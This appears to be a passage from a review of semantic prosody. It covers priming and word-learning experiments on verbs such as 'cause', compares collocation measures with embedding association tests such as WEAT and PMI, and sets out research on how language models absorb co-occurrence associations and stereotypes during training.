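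In their 2022 experiments, Hauser and Schwarz used the eight prosodic verbs and the matched control verbs described in the previous section as primes. Each verb appeared for a fifth of a second. In the first experiment, 78 students classified nouns such as "joy" and "racism". They were 26 milliseconds faster on pleasant nouns after a verb with positive prosody than after one with negative prosody, and 16 milliseconds faster on unpleasant nouns when the prosody was negative. None of the nouns was a strong collocate of any verb.

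The second experiment replaced the nouns with pictures, such as kittens and cockroaches, to remove any remaining chance that particular pairs of words simply belonged together. It also added verbs that people openly rate as pleasant or unpleasant. The average times for 89 students, in milliseconds, were:

| Type of verb | Pleasant picture, positive verb | Pleasant picture, negative verb | Unpleasant picture, positive verb | Unpleasant picture, negative verb |
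|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly pleasant or unpleasant | 567 | 615 | 612 | 569 |
| Prosodic | 576 | 613 | 628 | 582 |
| Control | 600 | 592 | 586 | 573 |

Prosodic verbs had nearly as large an effect as openly pleasant and unpleasant verbs, and the difference was not significant. The control verbs showed no matching effect, so the small differences in the prosodic verbs' own ratings probably do not explain the result.

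These experiments are good evidence that people associate words like "cause" with unpleasantness even when there is no sentence to interpret and no writer's intentions to infer. Hauser and Schwarz go further in their review and conclude that prosody can influence people without extensive inferences about what a writer meant. That holds for reaction times, but it doesn't follow that the same association produced the judgments about endocrination. Pressing a key 40 milliseconds sooner is very different from deciding that something is bad, and nobody gave the same participants both tasks.

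Another weakness is the small number of words tested. In the first priming experiment, students classified pleasant nouns 21 milliseconds faster after the negative control verbs than after the positive ones, a significant effect in the wrong direction. No theory of prosody predicts this effect, and it is about as large as the effects for the prosodic verbs. With only four verbs in each group, the quirks of one or two can move an average that far. The picture experiment reproduced the main result but used the same eight prosodic verbs. Testing more students improves the estimate for those eight but provides little evidence about the rest of the 307 candidates in Hauser and Schwarz's rough count.

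The judgment experiments have the same problem, since most of the findings about whole sentences come from "cause" and "produce". The same two researchers also ran the repeat experiments described so far. Other researchers provide some earlier support. Hauser cites a 2009 experiment in which Ellis and Frey found priming from verbs with semantic prosody, though their list included words that are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves.

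In a later paper on the phrase "utterly content", Hauser and J. G. Hillman argue that prosody also affects "nuanced inferences beyond just valence", or more than whether something seems good or bad. This view is closer to Sinclair's idea of prosody.

### Does the text shape the association?

People's automatic associations with a word, including words for social groups, often match the words that appear near it in text. According to the causal embedding hypothesis, text helps to create or reinforce these associations as well as reflecting them. The hypothesis comes from research on word embeddings. Hauser and Schwarz credit a 2020 review by Caliskan and Lewis with describing the difficulty of testing it. The proposed mechanism is ordinary associative learning. In earlier laboratory work, people came to like neutral words more after repeatedly seeing them paired with pleasant words shown too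 briefly to notice.

As with the stereotypes discussed in the first section, an openly held belief could produce both the text and the association. For example, people say they prefer flowers to insects, and names of flowers tend to appear near pleasant words and names of insects near unpleasant ones. Social groups add a complication, because people may conceal what they believe about them.

Stated belief is a much weaker explanation for "cause", which raters call neutral. Hauser and Schwarz point out that nobody has a social reason to hide a dislike of the word. However, different people did the ratings and the priming task, and the authors say that testing the same people on both would give stronger evidence.

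Even without that rival explanation, the direction of influence would be unclear. Hauser and Schwarz did not change what anyone had read, and they accept that existing associations could have shaped how people use the words, or that associations and usage could reinforce each other. It may also be that people ask about causes mostly when something has gone wrong, and that this habit produces both the pattern in the text and the association, without either causing the other.

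One way to test this is to compare groups of readers. Hauser and Schwarz note that scientists, and people who learned English as a second language, may have seen "cause" alongside different words than other readers have. If what people read shapes their associations with the word, these groups' reactions to it should differ accordingly. But the groups also differ in other ways, so an experiment that controls what people read would be more convincing.

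### Giving invented words good and bad company

In *How emotion is learned* (2020), Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman taught people nine invented words, including "plurk" and "ceammy", by placing each in five short passages. The passages for a word were all pleasant, all neutral or all unpleasant. In one set, somebody uses the unfamiliar object to dig a hole. The diggers are friends planting flowers in the pleasant version, people working outdoors in the neutral one, and murderers disposing of a body in the unpleasant one. Researchers have since adapted this design for language models.

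The word itself always stood for something ordinary, such as a tool, a food or a boat. Different participants read the same word in different kinds of passage, so the word's sound could not explain the results. Afterwards, participants rated how each word made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9.

With the first set of passages, words from pleasant passages scored about 0.8 of a point higher than words from unpleasant ones. This difference appeared in both a small laboratory group and an online group of 113, and it was still there a week later. A second set, tried on 32 people in the laboratory and 104 online, produced essentially no difference. A third set, tried on 118 people online, produced a difference of about 0.4 of a point.

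Snefjella and colleagues suggest that the second set failed because its passages were easier to understand, so readers relied less on emotional clues, or because the passages were not unpleasant enough. The second explanation fits only part of the data. Other raters had scored the passages, and the gap between pleasant and unpleasant ones was smallest in the second set, at 3.2 points, compared with 3.6 in the first and 4.6 in the third. But the third set had only about half the effect of the first, despite its larger gap. In all three sets, the words took on no more than a fraction of the feeling in the passages.

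Unlike the priming studies, these experiments manipulate the company a word keeps, and they show that this alone can give a new word a pleasant or unpleasant connotation. They are less informative about a word like "cause", whose meaning people already know. A reader who has met plurks only in the hands of murderers, and has never been told what a plurk is, might reasonably conclude that it is a nasty sort of tool. That is a guess about the object, which a reader who already knows the word's meaning doesn't need to make.

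In *The Generation Mechanism of Semantic Prosody in Neologisms*, Wu and Li (2024) tested whether repeating a passage affects how readers feel about a word in it. They gave 196 Chinese secondary-school pupils nine obscure words to learn. Some pupils read the same passage about each word five times, and others read five different passages with the same emotional tone. Only the repeated passages changed how the pupils felt about the words. After repetition, words from pleasant passages scored roughly 5% or 6% higher than words from neutral or unpleasant ones, but unpleasant passages did not lower the ratings below neutral.

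Wu and Li think that repetition makes the emotion familiar, and they call this the "double jujube tree" effect. The name comes from an essay in which Lu Xun says that one of the two trees behind his house is a jujube and so is the other. But Snefjella and colleagues found transfer from five different passages in two of their three sets, and Wu and Li based their passages on the template for one of those two sets. The participants differed in age and language, which might explain the disagreement.

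The disagreement matters because readers meet "cause" and its collocates in thousands of different sentences, which is closer to the varied condition. If variety prevented transfer, ordinary reading could hardly give "cause" its unpleasant associations. A simpler possibility is that varied examples also work but need more than five encounters, which neither experiment tested.

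## How do embedding association tests differ from collocation measures?

Collocation measures count the words that occur near a word such as "cause". An embedding association test compares the embedding of "cause" with those of listed pleasant and unpleasant words, and it can give "cause" a negative score even if none of the listed words appears near it. The two approaches agree in many cases, but only collocation measures capture semantic prosody directly.

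### How a program learns an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A static embedding is the same wherever the word appears, so "cause" has the same list in "a worthy cause" and "cause an accident". Word2vec, a well-known program for making static embeddings, usually learns them by a method called skip-gram with negative sampling. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this method computes.

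The program gives every word two lists of numbers, one for its role as the central word in a window and one for its role as a neighbour. It goes through the corpus and pairs each word with each of its neighbours, such as "cause" with "damage". For every real pair it also makes several false ones, by joining "cause" to words drawn at random. To score a pair, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. It then adjusts the numbers so that real pairs score higher and false pairs score lower. A standard function turns the score, written w·c, into a probability that the pair is real:

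P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

The best possible score for a pair depends on how often the pair is real and how often it is false. In the invented corpus from earlier, "damage" fills 400 of the 80,000 positions after "cause", where chance would put 8. If the program makes five false pairs for each real one, it meets "cause" with "damage" about 40 times as a false pair. The odds that the pair is real are then 400 to 40, or 10 to 1, and the ideal score is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. In general, with k false pairs for each real one:

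w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here the PMI is log 50, or 3.9 in natural logarithms, and subtracting log 5, or 1.6, again gives 2.3. Skip-gram therefore approximates a table of PMI values, each lowered by the same constant, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour.

An embedding can only approximate the table because it has too few numbers. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia corpus had 189,533 different words, so the table would have about 36 billion cells, while an embedding usually has a few hundred numbers for each word. Training puts more weight on frequent pairs, so the errors tend to fall on rare ones. An embedding also can't reproduce the PMI of pairs that never occur together, which is minus infinity.

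The formula also applies only when a word's list is multiplied by a neighbour's list. Researchers usually discard the neighbour lists after training and compare the word lists with each other. Two words should have similar lists if their rows in the PMI table are similar, that is, if they have similar neighbours. Levy and Goldberg find this intuitive but know of no formal proof. GloVe, the other well-known program, adds each word's two lists together by default, so its similarities mix direct co-occurrence with shared neighbours.

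### From similarities to a score

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It runs from −1 to 1:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| × |v|)

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used it to build the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort items from two topics while also sorting pleasant and unpleasant words. People respond faster when a topic shares a response key with words they associate with it.

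WEAT needs two sets of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant (A) and unpleasant (B). For each target word w, the researcher subtracts its average similarity to the unpleasant words from its average similarity to the pleasant ones:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The WEAT score is the gap between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of s(w) across all the target words:

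d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / SD of s(w) over X and Y

When the sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2. To check whether chance could explain a gap, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the target words between the two sets and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) still advises caution about WEAT results, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

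WEAT always compares two sets of words. To score "cause" alone, a researcher needs the single-word version, which Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, call the normalised association score:

score(w) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / SD of cos(w, x) over A and B

Suppose a word's average similarity is 0.10 to the pleasant words and 0.25 to the unpleasant words, and the standard deviation of its similarities across both lists combined is 0.10. Its score is (0.10 − 0.25) / 0.10 = −1.5, which means the word is closer to the unpleasant list by 1.5 standard deviations.

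A large score does not necessarily mean a strong association, because the score measures how consistently the two lists differ in their similarity to the word. A word with similarities of 0.010 and 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010 would also score −1.5, although it is barely similar to either list. The score also has no fixed relation to the 1-to-9 scale used for collocate valence.

### Occurring together and having similar neighbours

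Two words have a first-order association if they occur together, and a second-order association if they occur in similar contexts, whether or not they occur together. Apsel and Jones give "boat" and "dock" as an example of the first and "boat" and "ship" as an example of the second (*Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, 2025).

Semantic prosody is a first-order association, since "cause" gets its prosody from words that occur near it, such as "damage" and "pain". The similarity between two skip-gram word lists is mainly second-order, meaning that it depends on shared neighbours. "Cause" and "inflict" should have similar embeddings because both come before "damage" and "pain", even if few sentences contain both verbs. "Cause" and "cancer" often occur together, but "cancer" also occurs with "breast", "patients" and "diagnosed", which are not typical neighbours of "cause".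 The two kinds of association still tend to go together because unpleasant nouns occur near each other, so a word that appears near "pain", "death" and "disease" will share some neighbours with each of them.

Apsel and Jones measured how much first-order and second-order association differ. They ran the ten original WEAT comparisons on a sample of web text with about 67 million words, replacing cosine similarity with a direct measure of each kind of association. For first-order association they used PMI, with negative values set to zero. For second-order association they compared the strongest neighbours of each word. Nine of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the first-order data, but only five were in the second-order data. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were in both, with effect sizes of 1.02 and 1.39.

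The two measures sometimes gave opposite results, so one cannot be reliably inferred from the other. First names typical of young people had a stronger first-order association with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones (p = 0.012), but the same names in the same text were closer to the unpleasant words in the second-order data (p = 0.007).

Apsel and Jones suggest that people express praise directly and criticism more indirectly. However, the names they tested for different racial groups showed broadly the same reversal, so this pattern may come from the formulas or the word lists and be weak evidence of how people write about the young. Pleasant words such as "love" and "family" might occur near names more often than unpleasant words such as "filth".

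Their results also show that a poor WEAT score doesn't imply that a group of words usually appears near unpleasant words. Black American names scored worse than White ones in the first-order data, but in the comparison with the most names, both groups were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The difference was larger for the White names.

### Which kind of measure is more accurate?

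There is no known correct value for how biased a text is, so researchers have compared the measures with facts outside the text. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, scored occupations by how strongly they are associated with women or men in Wikipedia, and compared the scores with the share of women in each job in the United States.

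They expected second-order measures to pick up irrelevant material. For example, "nurse" and "she" both occur near "midwife", which raises their similarity, but "midwife" also carries information about medical work. When they traced the score for "CEO", the neighbours that moved it most towards men included "billionaire" and "Lazard", the name of a bank.

First-order measures mostly did better than second-order ones. Rekabsaz and colleagues compared both with census figures for 96 occupations. With skip-gram embeddings, the correlation was 0.65 for the second-order measure and 0.70 for the first-order measure, which used the embeddings to reconstruct direct co-occurrence. With PMI counts that ignored negative values, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.64. They describe the first-order advantage as consistent, but with GloVe on a second set of 40 occupations, the second-order measure did better,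 at 0.61 to 0.57.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, found almost no difference on another version of this task. Correlations with women's share of each occupation were 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe, and 0.69 for PMI. For names that both men and women have, the correlations were 0.75 for both skip-gram and GloVe, and 0.78 for PMI.

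So counting neighbours loses little accuracy, at least for gender. But these comparisons assume that writing reflects the job market. If a corpus exaggerated the share of nurses who are women, an accurate measure of the corpus would match the job market less well. Gender is also easier to measure than prosody, because a short list such as "she, her, woman" defines it fairly well, while no short list covers everything unpleasant.

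### Tracing a score to the text

The PMI measure that Valentini and colleagues used has a simple interpretation. Adapted to pleasantness, it is

PMI(w, unpleasant list) − PMI(w, pleasant list) = log [ P(w | unpleasant) / P(w | pleasant) ]

where P(w | unpleasant) is the probability of finding the word near any word on the unpleasant list. It resembles Turney and Littman's score for praise and criticism, but it treats each list as a single unit. In the original gender version, "nurse" scored 1.32, which means that it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones. Anyone who doubts that figure can pull up the sentences and read them.

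The measure also has a margin of error. Suppose that "peddle" occurs 40 times near words from an unpleasant list and 20 times near words from an equally common pleasant list. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is 0.69. The standard error of the logarithm is roughly √(1/40 + 1/20), or 0.27, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. This calculation assumes that the occurrences are independent, so the interval would be too narrow if half of the 40 came from one article.

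Embedding scores are much harder to trace to specific passages than collocation measures. As Müller and colleagues explain, a score describes the whole corpus, and researchers cannot break it down into texts or sentences. Every number in an embedding depends on many word pairs, including pairs that do not contain the word being studied. The method that Rekabsaz and colleagues used on "CEO" recovers the neighbours that contribute most to a score, but it does not identify the sentences behind it.

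Second-order association has an advantage when data are sparse. If a corpus never puts "peddle" near "filth" but often puts it near words that resemble "filth", an embedding can capture the connection. A PMI measure misses it unless those words are on its list. Collocate valence avoids much of this problem because it uses all collocates that have published ratings rather than a short list chosen in advance.

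### Scores that depend on how common a word is

A measure of a word's associations should not change just because the word is rare. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested this by shuffling the words of the English Wikipedia into random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes any meaningful association between words, so a sound measure should show no bias in the shuffled text.

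In the shuffled text, the embedding measures found a gender bias that varied with word frequency. Skip-gram and GloVe both scored frequent words as male, and GloVe also scored rare words as female. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the unshuffled corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and the researchers think the embedding measures pick up this difference. The PMI measure had a slight male lean, but it was about the same for common and rare words. PMI also has a frequency problem, since its values for rare words are noisy.

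Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, left the text in order and randomly removed sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only 10,000 times. Random removal should not change which words typically appear near "he". But in the GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". They found similar shifts when they changed how often "poor" occurred and compared words with "rich" and "poor".

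This distortion can make one region of a country look more prejudiced than another. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a shared set of embeddings, then, for each area, updated a copy with 500,000 of that area's tweets. They ran WEAT on each copy, with Black and White names as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes.

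Van Loon and colleagues found that residents of areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test and in their self-reported feelings, with correlations of 0.23 for each. These links held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. But when the researchers controlled for the frequency of Black names relative to White ones, the coefficients fell to 0.06 and 0.10, and neither was significant.

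Their explanation is that pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and that embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get a high bias score whatever their residents write.

The correlations alone cannot prove this. Name frequency is closely correlated with the Black share of the population, and if that share affects how people write, adjusting for name frequency could remove a real difference along with the false one. However, the original results were odd, because higher WEAT scores went with *less* racial resentment and *less* opposition to affirmative action. The shuffling experiments also show that frequency can produce a bias score on its own, which makes the explanation more plausible.

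For prosody, the risk is greatest when the compared words differ greatly in frequency. "Peddle" is much rarer than "provide", so an embedding test could score it as more negative partly for that reason. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching words on frequency, or by running the test on a shuffled copy of the corpus and subtracting that result from the original score.

### Phrases, opposites and negation

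A collocation search can treat "set in" as a unit, or separate "cause for celebration" from "cause of death". But a static embedding exists only for the strings that the program treated as words during training. To get an embedding for "set in", a researcher has to join the two words before training, and the phrase must occur often enough for the program to learn it. An ambiguous word also has only one list of numbers for all its senses.

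Opposites are particularly difficult for second-order measures. "Ease" and "worsen" both occur near "pain", "symptoms" and "tension", so their embeddings should be fairly similar. Collocate valence has the same weakness, but a researcher can catch the mistake by reading the concordance lines.

Neither approach handles negation. "The drug causes pain" and "the drug never causes pain" both count as a co-occurrence of "cause" and "pain", and both give skip-gram an observed pair to learn from. Many researchers, including Apsel and Jones, delete very common words before counting, and the standard lists of these words usually include "not".

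### What embeddings show about prosodic words

Hauser and Schwarz applied an embedding test to the eight prosodic verbs from their priming experiments. They used word2vec embeddings trained on Google News and compared every tense of each verb with 25 positive words, such as "freedom" and "love", and 25 negative ones, such as "filth" and "vomit". A score of zero means the verb leans toward neither set.

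| Words | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Cause" | −1.05 | −1.35 to −0.75 |
| "Restore" | 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Four verbs with positive prosody | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.66 |
| Four verbs with negative prosody | −0.31 | −0.45 to −0.16 |
| Four control verbs matched to the positive group | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Four control verbs matched to the negative group | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 |

A thousand randomly chosen words averaged 0.01, so the embeddings as a whole did not lean either way.

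Hauser and Schwarz take these figures as support for their choice of words. The figures do support the choice of negative words, which scored 0.59 lower than their controls. The evidence for the positive words is weak, because they scored only 0.12 higher than their controls and the two intervals overlap heavily. The two methods also gave different results for the control groups, which both leaned positive in the embeddings but not by collocate valence. This may be partly because the collocates came from a general corpus of American English and the embeddings from news.

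"Cause" also seems to account for most of the negative result. If the group score is roughly the average of its four verbs, then "commit", "ease" and "peddle" averaged only about −0.06. Frequency is unlikely to explain the score for "cause", because it is a very common verb and the pattern that van Loon and colleagues describe would tend to make common words look more pleasant.

### Do the scores match people's reactions?

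Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, tried to predict the average results of 95 Implicit Association Tests, drawn from about 200,000 complete responses. Each test compared two topics, such as dogs and cats or astrology and science. The usual WEAT word lists accounted for 13% of the variation in the results. Replacing them with thousands of words that people had rated for valence raised the figure to 20%.

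Bhatia and Walasek reached 26% with another method. They fitted a regression that predicts a word's human valence rating from its embedding, then used it to estimate the valence of each topic. The regression learns which combinations of numbers in an embedding go with pleasantness, whereas WEAT gives every word on its lists the same weight.

Some of the regression's mistakes came from relying on single words and phrases. It wrongly predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" also means a drug and a fuel. It also predicted a preference for old people over young people, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of the phrase they looked up. The regression explained 55% of the variation in tests that used words but only 12% in tests that used pictures.

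The regression was worse at predicting what people said about the topics. Of eleven self-report measures, it best predicted participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes, at 13%. This fits the findings on "cause", where reactions followed the surrounding words more closely than ratings did. But the tests covered topics people have opinions about, so they do not show that embeddings can predict reactions to a neutral verb.

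Müller and colleagues tested whether readers notice the associations that embeddings measure. Using German news, they built pairs of sentences that linked Italians to fear or admiration through a third word. In one pair, one sentence says that an Italian actor keeps his private life private, and the other praises an actor's "admirable" performance. In another pair, one sentence says that an Italian politician blames the government for an "escalation", and the other says that a mayor fears an escalation of violence.

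They removed every other mention of Italians from the corpus, added 347 pairs of one kind, and trained GloVe on the result 100 times. They did this for each kind of pair and for a set of control sentences. The typical scores were in the expected order, with admiration highest and fear lowest. Then 1,937 people each read 50 of the sentences. Compared with the control group, people who read the fear sentences thought the portrayal of Italians was clearly more negative, and people who read the admiration sentences thought it was more positive. But the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did.

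Müller and colleagues conclude that the embedding measure was valid in this case, and they ask for separate checks in others. But the experiment doesn't show that readers picked up the indirect link, because "escalation" is itself an unpleasant word and appeared in the same sentence as "Italian". A count of first-order collocates, which the study did not include, might have predicted the readers' answers just as well.

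The table below matches common research questions to the measures that suit them.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does a neutral word usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words? | Collocate valence | "Ease" scores as negative and "lack" as positive |
| How much more often does a word occur near one list than another, and could chance explain it? | Difference in PMI, with a margin of error | Misses synonyms that are not on the lists; noisy for rare words |
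| Does a word have the same sort of neighbours as pleasant or unpleasant words, even if it rarely meets them? | Single-word embedding score | Depends on word frequency; hard to trace to sentences |
| Do two groups of words differ in their associations? | WEAT | Both groups may lean the same way; depends on word frequency |
| What automatic preference will people show between two topics? | The regression used by Bhatia and Walasek | Ambiguous names and rare phrases |
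| What attitude does a phrase express in a particular construction? | Reading concordance lines | Slow, and readers may disagree |

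## How do co-occurrence patterns enter a model during training?

As the first section explained, a model learns co-occurrence patterns because matching them improves its predictions. But using the rest of the passage also improves its predictions, and this can make the words that usually appear near any single word much less important.

The studies in this section tracked how models learned stereotypes, general knowledge and facts during training. None tested a prosodic word such as "cause", so they show only how models pick up associations in general. Any conclusion about prosodic words is an inference from these results.

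### Learning the average for one word

Suppose that 70% of the continuations after "caused" in the training text are negative. Let q be the total probability that the model gives to negative continuations. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then

loss(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

A model that has learned nothing about "caused" might set q at 0.50, for a loss of 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 when q is 0.70, the rate in the corpus. At 0.90 it rises to 0.765, which is higher than the loss at 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model towards the corpus rate and penalises it for overestimating that rate.

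After each sentence, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that came next a little more likely. The correction is larger when the model gave that word a lower probability. In this example, q is the model's probability of a negative continuation, and seven out of ten typical sentences continue negatively. At q = 0.50, each negative continuation pushes q up with a force of 0.5, and each other continuation pushes it down with the same force, so q rises. At q = 0.70, the seven upward pushes have a force of 0.3 each and the three downward pushes have a force of 0.7 each. Both total 2.1, so q stops moving.

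In this process, the model learns separate probabilities for "damage", "pain", "delays" and thousands of other words, but nothing marks which of them are negative. The probabilities for the unpleasant words happen to add up to 70%.

### Using the rest of the passage

A model usually has more context than one verb. Suppose that half of the occurrences of "caused" are in passages about accidents and illness, where 95% of the continuations are negative, and half are in technical passages, where 45% are. The average is still 70%. But a model that can distinguish the two kinds of passage can predict 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other, so its average loss falls to 0.443. This is 0.168 lower than the loss of a model that predicts only the overall rate, and a larger reduction than the 0.082 that came from learning the overall rate.

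The 70% figure adds little to such a model's predictions when the earlier text indicates what kind of passage it is. The figure is still the best guess when the earlier text gives no hint, for example in a document that opens with "It caused". An ideal predictor would therefore behave much like the readers in Hauser's experiments, for whom the verb mattered mainly when the outcome was unfamiliar.

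The verb can still carry some information in a detailed passage. If writers on a given topic choose "caused" over "produced" mainly for bad results, the model's loss is lowest when its predictions reflect that. The relevant co-occurrences are those in similar passages, not those in the corpus as a whole.

### From word frequency to longer sequences

Real models approach this ideal in stages. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Most were transformers, the standard design, but some used one of two other designs.

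They compared the models' predictions with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, so the 2-gram probability of "damage" after "caused" is how often "damage" follows "caused" in the corpus. They tested the models on words in natural sentences that did not appear in the training data.

At first the models' predictions mostly tracked how common each word was. Then they came closest to the 2-gram probabilities, then to the 3-gram probabilities, and so on up to sequences of five words. The order was the same for every design, size and training corpus. So at some point early in training, a model's predictions after "caused" probably look a lot like a linguist's list of collocates. Later, the larger models' predictions moved further from these short-sequence probabilities than the smaller models' did, perhaps because smaller models lack the capacity to learn more complex relations.

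Michaelov and colleagues also tested how well three simple measures together explained the probabilities that models gave to words: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and the similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the words around it. At a peak early in training, the three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in these probabilities. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but never dropped below half.

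Similarity to the context mattered even after controlling for the other two measures. This suggests that "caused" could raise the probability of an unpleasant word that never followed it in the training data. Models tend to give higher probability to words that resemble their context, and Hauser and Schwarz found that the embedding of "cause" is closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

These percentages don't show that a model works by looking up counts, because any good predictor of English will agree much of the time with n-gram probabilities, which are fairly good predictions themselves. The effects of longer context would be in the unexplained part, which is close to half in the largest models.

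Two other studies suggest that counts of neighbouring words are a limited guide to what a transformer learns. Kabir (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, found that social bias in n-gram models depended heavily on how many words of context they used, while transformers were more robust. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) tested whether PMI could predict which of two modifiers a model prefers to put next to a noun. If the preference came from association strength, the modifier with the higher PMI should usually be closer to the noun. In three models, the preferred order fit this prediction only 52% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. PMI may predict good and bad associations better than it predicts word order, which is a matter of grammar, but a pattern in the counts is not enough to explain a model's preference.

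### Stereotypes appear early

For stereotypes, there is more direct evidence that a model's preferences follow co-occurrence counts. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints from several model families on pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The pairs came from two sets, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 items) and StereoSet (2,106 items). A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length, so a score of 50% means no overall preference.

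They then counted words in samples of the text that two of the models had learned from, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers publish their training data. For each pair they calculated

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Suppose "lazy" occurs near "Italy" six times as often as "diligent" does, but is also three times as common in the corpus overall. "Lazy" is then twice as strongly associated with "Italy" as "diligent" is, and ΔPMI is log₂ 2, or 1. "Near" meant within 40 words on either side, whereas Hauser and Schwarz used a window of four words for prosody.

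Before training, ΔPMI did not correlate with the models' preferences. From about step 2,000, the correlation was consistently positive and statistically significant in both models and on both sets of pairs. Each step adjusts the model on about two million tokens, so this took roughly four billion tokens. The correlation, which controlled for sentence length and word frequency, held for most types of stereotype. Yahia and colleagues show its size only in charts, so it is hard to say how much of a model's preference the counts explain.

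The correlations they do report, 0.80 to 0.96, are between a checkpoint's overall bias score and its ability to predict the last word of a story passage. Both rise steeply early in training and then level off. Any two quantities that follow this pattern will be strongly correlated, whether or not they are connected.

In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs bias score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. It went from 46.1% before training to 58.1% at that point, and ended at 59.7%. Most of the rise came in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of pretraining, by which point the score had reached 54.9%.

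In a separate run with the same starting values, the score at step 2,000 was only 47.7%, so the link with the corpus appeared before the model preferred stereotypes on average. This is possible because the score only measures how many pairs a model leans towards, while the correlation depends on which ones.

A correlation like this can't show that co-occurrence produced the preference because, as with the stereotypes discussed earlier, stated opinions could explain both. The word "cause" would be a cleaner test. Researchers could apply the same method by checking, at each checkpoint, whether the gap between "caused" and "produced" in the corpus predicts the gap in the model's continuations.

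### How much depends on chance and on the choice of text?

Two models trained on the same text can still differ, because developers start each one with random internal numbers and shuffle the text. A number called the seed determines those starting numbers and the order of the text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. The models' final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

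The range was much wider for some types of stereotype. Scores for physical appearance ran from 45.8% to 65.3%, but there are only 72 such pairs, so a change in 14 of them accounts for the whole range. Prosody experiments often use even fewer words, so the seed is likely to affect the result of testing eight prosodic verbs on a single model.

They also compared 25 models with one billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of text. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, about twice the range across seeds. StereoSet scores ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%, not much wider than the range across seeds. They used only one seed per mixture, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

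The largest clear effect came from heavy filtering. A model trained on a large web corpus scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs. Another model, trained only on the 3% of that corpus that an automatic classifier rated most educational, scored 52.0%. The 95% intervals for these scores do not overlap. On StereoSet, however, the same filter lowered the score by two points, which is within the margin of error.

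Other changes had mixed effects. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping the top 10% of documents as ranked by a different classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one starting corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. The choice of text clearly can matter, but these mixtures differ in too many ways to isolate the patterns responsible. Identifying those patterns requires experiments that add or remove chosen passages, which a later section covers.

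### What post-training left in place

Post-training barely changed the overall scores. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs just before post-training and 59.7% afterwards.

Yahia and colleagues also measured how strong the preferences were by comparing the log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. For stereotypes about professions, the average gap grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The decrease in Llama was not statistically significant, nor were the small decreases for race in all three models.

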